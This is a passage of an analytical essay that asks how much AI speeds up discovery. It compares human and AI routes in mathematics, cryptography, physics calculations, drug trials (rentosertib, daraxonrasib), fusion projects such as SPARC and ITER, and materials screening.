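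People had already come very close. In 1995 three computer scientists found a linear-time method that relies on random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published a method that doesn't, and its running time exceeds linear time by a factor below five for any network that could physically exist. Two years later Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran proved that no method based on comparing the costs of links could beat theirs by more than a constant factor, but they couldn't work out how fast theirs was.

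If the new algorithm also works by comparing edge weights, as in the standard form of the problem, then Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm must run in linear time too. People would have had a linear-time algorithm for 24 years without being able to prove that it was linear. They would probably have found a proof eventually, but it is hard to say when, because the question had been open since 2002. The delay did little practical harm, because the older algorithms were already almost as fast.

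### A weakness in a signature scheme

The timing of a discovery can matter a lot in cryptography. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a message or software update is genuine. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. For a key with 128 bits of strength, that cuts the work of breaking it from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

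The attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in AI usage, or roughly $1,700 an hour, which is far more than most cryptographers earn. The same money could pay for about half a year of an expert's time, so the AI might still have been cheap per discovery.

Human researchers would have had a good chance of finding the weakness in HAWK. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, another candidate signature scheme, with an attack that takes a weekend on a laptop. In the same year Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for exchanging secret keys, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both schemes had survived more than four years of public review. If HAWK had lasted as long, researchers would have found the weakness two or three years later.

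Nobody was using HAWK yet, so its designers could simply withdraw it. If people had found the same attack after companies had built HAWK into millions of devices, replacing it would have cost far more than $100,000. A criminal or a foreign government might also have found the attack first and kept it secret.

### Physics calculations for three dollars

People can do the calculations in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026), since the test compares AI's answers with human solutions. Each of its 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. It also found errors in some of the human solutions, so several answers first counted as wrong turned out to be right.

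If an expert costs $900 a day including overheads, a calculation that takes a day costs at least 300 times as much when the expert does it directly. A physicist with a single problem might not care, but suppose a team wants to compare 10,000 versions of a theory, each needing its own calculation. GPT-6 Astra could do them for about $30,000, while one expert working 220 days a year would need 45 years and $9 million. No funder is likely to pay for that, so the team would pick a few versions without knowing whether they were the right ones.

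This advantage comes entirely from speed and cost. The problems are also well defined, with a single right answer, so the test shows little about how well AI chooses which calculations to do.

### Is a proof that nobody can read the same result?

The in-principle argument assumes that people and AI would arrive at the same result, but the first version of Alpöge's proof looked nothing like one a person would write. It was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Reading it at five seconds a line, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, would take almost 14 years.

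Checking the proof by computer was much faster than reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day after the proof's release, when independent groups had run it through several checking programs and confirmed that it proves the right statement. This was possible because people had already written a formal version of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. By comparison, understanding a new human proof well enough to trust it can take months or years, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* points out.

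For a mathematician who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true, a correct proof by an AI is as good as one by a human. Williams notes that hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow from the hypothesis. Any correct proof would establish those consequences.

Many mathematicians want more than that. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread view that proofs were only ever a proxy for the real goal, human understanding. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them, with this proof last. When OpenAI released 372 results at once in October 2026, people appeared to understand almost none of them, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

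Human mathematicians have also produced a proof that probably nobody has read in full. The classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, originally took more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors. But each author understood a part and could explain it to others. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, it included large parts that nobody understood or could explain.

The proof is already becoming easier to read. Five days after its release, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines, which somebody reading at the same pace could finish in about ten weeks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, but it still leaves 13 of the steps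 without a full proof.

Explanations of this kind also need checking. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of another famous AI result, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, doesn't match the written proof that came with it, so the computer had checked a different argument from the one people were reading.

If understanding is the goal, the comparison should include the time people spend working out the ideas. Suppose that mathematicians need four years to understand the Riemann proof properly, while a corrected version of Masullo's draft would have been ready in two. AI would then have provided the theorem sooner but the understanding later. There could also be lasting harm. Shortly before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution could "contaminate" the problem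 as a source of further advances. The AI's approach came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American. Others might have learned more by developing it themselves.

This matters less for a drug or a battery. Patients benefit from a drug that works even if nobody can explain why, and doctors have used many such drugs. Understanding how a drug works still helps researchers predict side effects and design the next one.

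### Why "in principle" doesn't settle the choice

None of these cases shows that AI is necessary. People had come close to the new algorithm, had broken schemes like HAWK and had solved the physics problems themselves. The Riemann proof is the least certain case, but nothing in it so far suggests ideas that people can't learn. The argument that people could reach the same results in principle is therefore probably right, at least for the discoveries AI has made so far. Anyone who says that only superintelligence can cure cancer should have to explain which part of the work people could never do.

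Even if human researchers could reach the same results in principle, they might need too much time or money, and some results are worthless if they arrive late. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson ran into this problem when he tried to forecast the weather by hand during the First World War. He spent about six weeks calculating how it would change over six hours, and his answer was badly wrong. In 1922 he estimated that 64,000 people could calculate fast enough to keep up with the weather. Forecasting therefore didn't require electronic computers in principle, but nobody assembled that workforce, and useful forecasts of this kind came only with electronic computers.

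By the same reasoning, if Deutsch is right that thinking is a kind of computation, a machine could in principle do any research that a person can. That claim also gives no date or budget, so it is no reason to wait for such a machine. A funder choosing between human researchers and AI has to estimate when each would produce a particular result and at what cost. In medicine and energy, the timing and cost depend heavily on experiments and trials, which none of these four cases required.

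## Medicine: from drug candidate to patient on each route

Nobody can yet show by reasoning or simulation alone that a new drug works in people, so developers have to test it in growing numbers of volunteers and patients. This testing takes about nine years on average, and most drugs fail along the way. How much AI could speed up the arrival of new treatments depends on how much it can shorten the testing and how many failures it can prevent.

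### From a biological target to an approved drug

Drug development usually starts with choosing a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to drive a disease. This is mainly cognitive work, although laboratory experiments have to confirm the choice. Chemists then look for a compound that acts on the target and adjust it until it is potent, reaches the right part of the body and lasts long enough there. They can design compounds on a computer but have to make and test them physically. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time from a target to a candidate drug at three to five years. The candidate then goes through safety tests in animals, which are physical work and also require waiting, because some kinds of harm take months to appear.

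Trials in people have three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) summarises how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, describes them. In phase 1, 20 to 100 people take the drug so that doctors can check its safety and find a dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and gives the first indication of whether the drug works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The company then sends its results to the regulator, which decides whether to approve the drug.

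| Stage | Main kind of work | Typical time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | Cognitive and physical | 3 to 5 years | |
| Phase 1 | Physical, with short waits | 2.3 years | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Physical, then waiting for outcomes | 3.6 years | 28% |
| Phase 3 | Physical, then waiting for outcomes | 3.3 years | 55% |
| Regulator's review | Cognitive | 1.3 years | 92% |

*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the times from phase 1 onwards, which add up to 10.5 years, for drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020. The success rates are for 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* Multiplied together, they give a drug entering phase 1 a 6.7% chance of approval, the lowest on record.

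*Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* contrasts an older estimate of $2.6 billion per approved drug with a more recent average of $879 million. Much of the money goes on trials. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers nine companies, which on average raised 24% of their capital before phase 1. If that is typical, free drug design would cut the total cost by a quarter at most.

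Much of the time in trials has nothing to do with biology. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Companies also take time between trials to analyse results, raise money and prepare for the next one. Drug Store News reports that these gaps totalled 17 months per drug in 2024, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by three months in 2025.

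Clinical development as a whole took ten years for drugs that finished in 2025, compared with 8.9 for those that finished in 2024. The 2025 drugs typically entered trials around 2015, long before today's AI existed, so the increase isn't evidence that AI has failed to help. A drug that AI designed recently is a better test of whether it helps.

### Rentosertib: a drug that AI found and designed

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and often kills the patient within a few years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI for both main cognitive steps. One system, PandaOmics, picked out a protein called TNIK as a target, and another, Chemistry42, generated and optimised the molecule, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*. *A Scoping Review of Emerging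 Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that once researchers knew the shape of the relevant part of TNIK, the system generated molecules that could bond with a particular spot on it and fill a deep pocket nearby. People made and tested the compounds, so rentosertib took the AI route only for the early cognitive work.

Insilico reported in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that it took about 18 months to get from target to drug candidate. This step usually takes three to five years, so Insilico was 2 to 3.3 times as fast. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution because the company itself measured both the time and the cost of about $150,000.

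The 18-month figure may also exclude the time spent building the AI. Critics raised the same objection to an earlier AI project that designed drugs against a protein called DDR1, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. The omission matters less if Insilico reuses the software on many drugs.

After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico tested rentosertib in 71 patients in China in a phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2. Insilico randomly assigned the patients to four groups of about 18, three on different doses and one on a placebo, and they took their pills for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease gets worse. Forced vital capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. Doctors consider a change of about 80 millilitres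 large enough to matter to a patient.

The results, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, are encouraging but uncertain. In a group of 18 patients, a few who happen to do well can shift the average a lot, and the margins of error for the two groups overlapped. A few patients also had liver problems. For comparison, the phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease, had 1,177 patients and found a benefit of 68.8 millilitres over placebo, according to AJMC's *Nerandomilast Slows Lung Function Decline in Patients With IPF* (2025).

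Insilico announced its own phase 3 trial in July 2026, in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib, Its AI-Empowered TNIK Inhibitor* (2026). The first patient took the drug on 9 September. About 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take either rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and the trial registry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. Approval in China could follow in 2030, but other countries may ask for trials of their own.

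Phase 1 began in early 2022, so if the schedule holds, rentosertib will have spent almost eight years in trials, close to the average, before anyone knows whether it works. AI saved 1.5 to 3.5 years at the start, and nothing so far suggests that it saved any time afterwards.

Very little of those eight years is spent waiting for the drug to act. Patients take it for 12 weeks in phase 2a and 52 weeks in phase 3, or 64 weeks in total. The phase 2a result came in 2024, and the first phase 3 patient took a pill almost two years later. Phase 3 should last 37 months. Treating the last patient takes 12 of those months, and most of the rest are for finding patients. A richer company could have opened more centres and prepared phase 3 before phase 2a ended, though it would have risked wasting the money spent on that preparation.

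### Daraxonrasib: a 40-day review after four decades of research

On 26 August 2026 the FDA approved daraxonrasib, a pill for pancreatic cancer that has spread. BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026) notes that the approval came only 40 days after Revolution Medicines submitted its application. In a trial of 500 previously treated patients, half of those on daraxonrasib lived at least 13.2 months, compared with 6.7 months on standard chemotherapy, according to the FDA.

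Daraxonrasib blocks RAS, a protein that drives most pancreatic cancers. Scientists discovered in 1982 that mutations in RAS genes cause human cancer, but for about 30 years most of them thought no drug could block the protein, because its surface has few pockets for a molecule to hold on to. Daraxonrasib gets round this problem with the help of cyclophilin A, a common protein in human cells. The chemists started from sanglifehrin, a compound made by soil bacteria that sticks to cyclophilin A. Guided by crystal structures, they remodelled it until the compound and cyclophilin A together could clamp on to RAS.

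AI doesn't seem to have chosen daraxonrasib's target or designed the molecule, although chemists nearly always use some modelling software. The drug is therefore a fair example of the direct route. It took 44 years to get from the discovery of the mutations to an approved drug that works on most of them. The drug's trials took only about four years, from the first patients in 2022 to the application in July 2026, which is less than half the average.

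The 40 days make the review look faster than it was. The company could send in data before the full application under a scheme called Real-Time Oncology Review, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*. The drug also had a priority voucher, which the FDA gives to a small number of products. Approval came 6.5 months before the FDA's deadline, which is a better measure of the time saved.

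For these patients, 6.5 months is a long time, because half of those on chemotherapy in the trial died within 6.7 months. Many people who were eligible in August would have died by the deadline. Some could already get the drug under an early-access scheme, which the FDA had authorised within two days of the request (CancerNetwork, 2026). The FDA only had to decide to put reviewers on the application sooner, and none of this required AI. But the FDA has a limited number of reviewers, and a drug that doubles survival is easier to judge than one with a small benefit and serious side effects.

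### How AI-derived drugs have done in trials

No AI-discovered drug had received full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, on 18 November 2026. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* lists 46 drugs up to 9 October, and none of the leading AI-discovered candidates is among them. Regulators don't record whether AI helped to discover a drug, so every count depends on how the person counting defines "AI-discovered".

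The most careful recent count seems to be in a 2026 conference abstract described in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). The abstract lists 117 drugs from 63 companies that were developed with help from AI and had entered trials. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and only eight had completed phase 2. Looser definitions give totals above 170. At least two AI-derived drugs, rentosertib and GB-0895, are now in phase 3. GB-0895 is an asthma antibody that its developer, Generate Biomedicines, says it optimised with AI.

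Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, could be the first approved drug to carry the AI label. It has completed phase 3, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, used machine learning and physics simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. But the target was already known, and a rival's drug against the same protein has been on the market since 2022, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Nimbus's head of research said that "first AI-approved drug" isn't the term he would use. Approval would be better evidence for the tool-assisted route than for the AI route.

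AI-derived drugs have done unusually well in phase 1. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 that had completed it by the end of 2023 were successful. That is 88%, compared with a historical range of 40 to 65%. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because even if the true rate were 65%, 24 drugs would do this well only about 1% of the time.

BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a phase 2 success rate of 40% for drugs developed with AI, compared with an industry average of 29%, but the 40% covers just ten trials. If AI made no difference, ten trials would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

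Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, finds similar results in a newer comparison between programmes at small companies that use AI and programmes at similar companies that don't. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in phase 1, well above the rate for the others, while phase 2 success rates were about the same. Roland argues that if AI were merely getting weak drugs through phase 1, more of them would fail in phase 2. This is a good argument, although the number of programmes is small.

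Two things could explain why the advantage appears only in phase 1. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and most AI-derived drugs act on well-understood targets with familiar chemistry, which makes safety problems less likely. The chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues make this point, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Also, phase 2 often reveals that a drug's target has little to do with the disease, and a better molecule can't fix that. In most of the programmes in Roland's comparison, AI designed a molecule for a known target. AI that finds better targets could raise the phase 2 success rate, which makes rentosertib a more informative test than most.

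Some AI drugs have also failed. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that DSP-1181, which many people call the first AI-designed drug to enter trials, proved safe in phase 1, but its developers dropped it. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, also mentions VRG50635, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which didn't get past an early trial. Since 14 out of 15 ordinary drugs also fail, one or two failures mean little.

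### What would bring a drug to patients sooner

To compare different improvements using the times above, suppose a drug takes four years to get from target to candidate, then spends 9.2 years in trials and 1.3 years in review, for a total of 14.5 years. This leaves out the animal tests, which often add about a year.

| What changes | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.5 | 1 |
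| Review takes 40 days | 13.3 | 1.09 |
| No gaps between trials | 12.8 | 1.13 |
| Design takes 18 months, as for rentosertib | 12.0 | 1.21 |
| Instant design | 10.5 | 1.38 |
| Trials take half as long | 9.9 | 1.46 |
| Trials take half as long and review takes 40 days | 8.7 | 1.66 |
| All of these, with instant design | 4.7 | 3.08 |

(The last row doesn't count the gaps between trials separately, since they are part of the time that is halved.)

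Halving the length of trials would save more time than instant design. This is a realistic goal for some drugs, since daraxonrasib's trials took less than half the average time, and another cancer drug, adagrasib, needed only 2.9 years, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*. Faster trials and review would also increase the benefit of instant design. With both already fast, instant design would cut the total from 8.7 years to 4.7, a further 1.85-fold speed-up, compared with 1.38-fold if everything else stayed slow.

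The table describes a drug that succeeds, so it doesn't show the effect of preventing failures. If the failure rate at every stage halved, the chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 35%. Each successful drug would still take 14.5 years, but the same number of candidates would produce about five times as many approvals.

Failures add the most time when researchers have to try drugs one after another because they need what they learn from each failure for the next attempt. At today's success rates, a team would need, on average, 15 phase 1 trials, seven phase 2 trials and two phase 3 trials to get one approval. If a failed trial takes as long as a successful one, running them all in sequence would take about 68 years, including the reviews. If each phase failed half as often, the process would take 20 years, making it 3.4 times faster.

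Companies test many candidates at once, so the true gain in time is smaller than in this sequential calculation. For a common cancer with dozens of drugs in trials, the first drug may arrive hardly any sooner. For a disease like Alzheimer's, where one idea dominated research for decades, the sequential calculation is probably more accurate.

By the same calculation, failures in phase 2 matter more than failures in phase 1. If AI raised the phase 1 success rate from 47 to 75%, as in Roland's comparison, and changed nothing else, the 68 years would fall to 55. If it doubled the phase 2 success rate instead, they would fall to 38. So far, the evidence that AI improves success rates is from phase 1, where the improvement would save fewer years.

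All these figures count from when a company has a target. *Timelines of translational science* counts from much earlier, when the line of research that made a drug possible began. The median time from then to the first approval was 36 years, including 29 before any trial. If AI could have removed all 29, the drugs would have arrived about five times as fast, even with trials as slow as they are now.

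This is a better argument for the AI route than faster drug design is. Chemists thought for 30 years that no drug could target RAS, at least partly because nobody had the right idea. An AI that had suggested the trick with cyclophilin A in 1995 would have saved far more time than any reform of trials. But AI couldn't have saved all 30 years, because chemists needed crystal structures, cell experiments and laboratory methods that didn't exist in the 1980s, and somebody would have had to develop them first.

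### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

Optimists reply that trials are slow partly because most drugs are mediocre. Amodei, for example, expects better science to make trials smaller and cheaper. More effective drugs do need smaller trials, because the number of patients required falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients for the same certainty.

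For example, rentosertib's advantage over placebo in phase 2a was about 119 millilitres, 1.7 times nerandomilast's, so a trial of it should need about a third as many patients. Insilico plans to enrol 320, compared with 1,177 for nerandomilast. If the phase 2a result was partly luck, though, 320 may be too few to detect the real effect. The smaller trial also saves time only on recruitment. Both companies chose to treat patients for 52 weeks, because the lung disease gets worse slowly and doctors need to know whether the benefit lasts.

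Choosing the right patients also helps. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* compared cancer drugs that doctors match to patients using a biological test, usually for a mutation, with those they give more widely. The matched drugs spent a median of 58.8 months in trials, and the others 93.5 months. Some of this 1.6-fold speed-up may arise because researchers can match a drug to patients only when they already understand the disease fairly well, and such drugs would probably have moved faster anyway. AI that finds more of these matches could bring trial times for other diseases closer to the lower figure.

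Better early predictors of how patients will do would shorten trials the most. A cancer trial can measure whether tumours shrink within weeks, while measuring survival can take years. The FDA already accepts such predictors for some serious diseases through its accelerated approval programme, and drugs that use it finish their trials about three years sooner. In the 14.5-year example, those three years would be almost as much time as instant design would save.

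But predictors can be badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming that this would prevent deaths. Researchers later ran a large trial and found that the drugs were killing people. An AI trained on data from thousands of patients may well find better predictors than doctors have, but researchers still have to check them against what eventually happens to patients. For a new kind of drug, that means running at least one long trial before relying on the predictor.

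Some reforms don't depend on better science. In an adaptive trial, researchers look at the results partway through and can then add patients or concentrate on the group that benefits most. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* suggests that this might raise the success rate in phase 3 from 63% to between 70 and 80%. This is a hypothesis, but if it is right, the same number of phase 3 trials would produce 11 to 27% more successful drugs. Companies could also pay for more trial centres and plan the next trial before the current one ends. AI could help to find suitable patients and prepare the paperwork, but these reforms depend mostly on money and organisation.

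If every delay of this kind disappeared, the limit would be the time it takes to see an effect in patients. For rentosertib, that is the 64 weeks of treatment plus a few more for phase 1, or about a sixth of the time its trials will actually take. Other diseases have very different limits. Doctors could tell after 16 weeks that zasocitinib cleared patients' skin. Pancreatic cancer kills so quickly that a trial can show longer survival within a year or two. At the other extreme, a trial of a drug to prevent dementia in healthy 50-year-olds might take 20 years to show an effect. A blood test that reliably predicted dementia would shorten that, but to check such a test, researchers need blood samples from people whose later health they know, which some long-running health studies have already stored.

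## Energy: fusion, batteries and new materials on each route

Energy researchers have to wait for reactors, test samples and factories. AI should help most where nobody yet knows what will work, and least where engineers know what to build but still have to build it. Fusion, batteries and solar power differ a lot in how much discovery and how much building they still need.

### What fusion has to achieve

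Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. Most projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only at around 100 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and touching a wall would cool the plasma and damage the wall. A tokamak uses strong magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from the walls of a ring-shaped chamber. The main alternative uses lasers to crush a tiny pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart.

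Physicists measure progress in fusion with Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy that heats the fuel. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) reports that only one machine, the US National Ignition Facility (NIF), has exceeded a Q of 1. In December 2022 its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target that released 3.15 megajoules, a Q of about 1.5. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the facility as a whole was far from producing net power.

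A power station needs a much higher Q. If its heating systems deliver half of the electricity they use to the plasma, and the station turns 40% of its heat back into electricity, it needs a Q of 4 just to run those heating systems. It needs a still higher Q to run its pumps and cooling and supply customers.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) reached ignition by the direct route. Construction took 12 years, from 1997 to 2009, and physicists then needed another 13. They had hoped to succeed by 2012, but their simulations were too optimistic, and they had to find out why by testing changes to the fuel capsule and laser pulse. Machine learning helped near the end. Before the successful shot, a model that combined simulations with results from earlier shots estimated its chance of ignition at 74%.

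Better AI might shorten a delay like those 13 years, because the machine was already built and the remaining problem was physics. If AI had halved the delay, the whole project would have taken 18.5 years instead of 25, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Even with no delay after construction, the speed-up would have been only 2.1 times.

### AI can already control a plasma

A plasma in a tokamak is unstable, so operators must constantly adjust the magnets to hold it in place. Engineers traditionally design a separate controller for each quantity they want to regulate. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced these controllers on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, with a single neural network that adjusted all 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. They trained the network in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gets rewards for good results.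 The network then produced several plasma configurations on the real machine, including one with two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

Two years later a team at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, used the same technique against tearing instabilities, in which the magnetic field lines break and the plasma can escape. Their system predicted an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to avoid it.

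Such controllers are now fairly common in fusion research. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites later work for DIII-D and for the Chinese tokamaks EAST and HL-3. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports an experiment on Britain's MAST Upgrade that used a related method.

*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) describes a network trained to control a plasma on the scale of ITER, the giant international tokamak under construction in France. The network adjusts the plasma's current, heating and shape to regulate its stored heat and its safety factor together. The safety factor helps to show how close the plasma is to becoming unstable. The network kept working when the researchers gave it biased measurements or replaced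 the physics model.

Training took up to 4,000 simulated runs of 200 seconds, or about nine days of plasma. A research tokamak that fires 2,000 five-second pulses a year would need 80 years to produce that much. Simulation therefore saves decades of machine time if the simulator is accurate enough. NIF's experience is a reason for caution. Choi and colleagues also tested their controller only on other simulations and left out the delays of real magnets and heating systems.

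### SPARC: using AI to operate a machine that people designed

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. It announced a partnership with Google DeepMind in October 2025. The two companies work on TORAX, DeepMind's open-source plasma simulator, which links several physics and AI models into one fast program. CFS's *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* describes how AI can search combinations of fuelling, heating and magnet currents for promising ways to run SPARC before it starts. It also describes how AI might later help control the plasma in real time, for example by steering hot exhaust so that no part of the wall overheats.

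A newer project, which CFS leads with US government funding, will build a detailed simulation of SPARC, called a digital twin, to plan and improve the machine's operation. Neither project changes SPARC's core design. According to the trade newsletter Commercial Fusion, DeepMind's role is to improve modelling and operation. Both projects are examples of the tool-assisted route, and they can save time only once SPARC is running.

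CFS installed the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets around the start of 2026 and expected to nearly finish the machine by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026). By late August it had tested 13 of the magnets and said SPARC would start operating in the "coming months". The company will start with low-powered plasmas and gradually raise the power until Q passes 1. Its engineers designed SPARC for a Q above 10, which leaves some room for error, but no tokamak has yet exceeded a Q of about 0.7.

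The direct route to fusion is expensive. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) raised another $1 billion in July, bringing its total to $4 billion. Shankland writes that experts who reviewed the early plans worried more about the magnets than the plasma. The company spent years on prototypes, tested one large magnet in 2021 and another of a different type in 2024, and then had to show it could make many that performed alike.

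### Where ITER's time has gone

ITER is a better guide to how long each kind of work takes, because its members have worked on it for so long. They aim for a Q of 10, with a plasma about 40 times as large as SPARC's. The table uses the schedule they adopted in 2024.

| Period | Main work | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 2001 | Designing the machine | 13 |
| 2001 to 2007 | Negotiating the site, the costs and the treaty | 6 |
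| 2007 to 2034 | Making the parts and assembling them | 27 |
| 2034 to 2039 | Running without tritium, then preparing to use it | 5 |

If AI had designed ITER instantly in 1988, the project would have taken 38 years instead of 51, a speed-up of 1.34 times. Halving the time for manufacture and assembly would have given a slightly larger speed-up of 1.36 times. Much of the construction delay came from faulty parts. Workers had to repair vacuum vessel sections that didn't fit together and replace cracked cooling pipes. AI might help catch such faults earlier, but workers would still have to cut, weld and inspect the steel.

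Assembly has recently gone well. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the team installed the sixth of nine modules almost six months ahead of schedule. Luo's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展* (2026), for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that the seventh followed on 25 and 26 November. It weighed nearly 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear, and the crew lowered it 30 metres into a gap with about five centimetres to spare on each side. The last two modules should be in place by the second quarter of 2027, and workers will then weld the ring shut.

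The strongest objection to this arithmetic is that a better design can make a machine quicker to build. SPARC is much smaller than ITER because its magnets are stronger. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's field can reach 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 for ITER, so a cubic metre of its plasma could in theory produce up to 28 times as much power. CFS expects to have SPARC working about nine years after the company was founded.

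The stronger magnets depend on a superconductor from a family that physicists discovered in 1987. An AI that found an even better one could shrink the next generation of reactors, which seems a more promising way to speed up fusion than faster control. But manufacturers needed decades to turn the 1987 material into long, reliable tape, and CFS tested its first large magnet 34 years after the discovery. Reactors also still need very heavy parts. *China completes world's largest fusion magnet, clearing key hurdle for 'artificial sun'* (Li and Tao, 2026) describes a new 582-ton magnet, one of 16 that its ring will need.

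### Testing materials under neutrons

Fast neutrons carry four fifths of the energy released when deuterium and tritium fuse, and they pass through the magnetic field into the walls. There they knock atoms out of position and create helium inside the metal, which can make it swell or turn brittle. Ordinary nuclear reactors produce mostly slower neutrons, so tests in them only partly show how well a material will last in a fusion plant.

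Researchers measure the damage in displacements per atom, the average number of times each atom gets knocked out of place. European plans for a demonstration power plant call for steel that can eventually withstand about 50. No existing facility can do that much damage to samples with neutrons of the right energy. Spain is building one, IFMIF-DONES, which should start work in the 2030s and would need about three years to reach 50 displacements per atom in a small batch of samples.

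AI could save years of testing bad alloys by using existing data to predict which ones will last. It could not replace the first real test at 50 displacements per atom, because no data of that kind exist for it to learn from. Engineers can avoid part of the wait by making the wall replaceable. CFS's original concept for ARC, the power plant that would follow SPARC, has an inner vessel that operators can replace, so the first plant wouldn't need a wall that lasts for decades. Frequent replacement would make the electricity more expensive, though.

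CFS plans to open the first ARC plant in the early 2030s, and Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from it. If each plant produces 400 megawatts, supplying 1% of the world's electricity would take about 90 plants. Even if AI made SPARC's experiments much faster, most of the time between SPARC succeeding and a noticeable effect on electricity bills would be spent building plants.

### Screening new materials by computer

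The search for new materials looks much more like drug discovery, since there are far too many possible compounds to make them all. A computer search usually starts from known crystals. Software swaps some elements for others to create new candidates, then estimates each candidate's energy. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds containing the same atoms has a lower energy. The standard method for calculating the energy, density functional theory, can take hours for a single crystal. A neural network trained on past calculations gives a rougher estimate in a fraction of a second, so researchers use it to choose which candidates to run through the full calculation.

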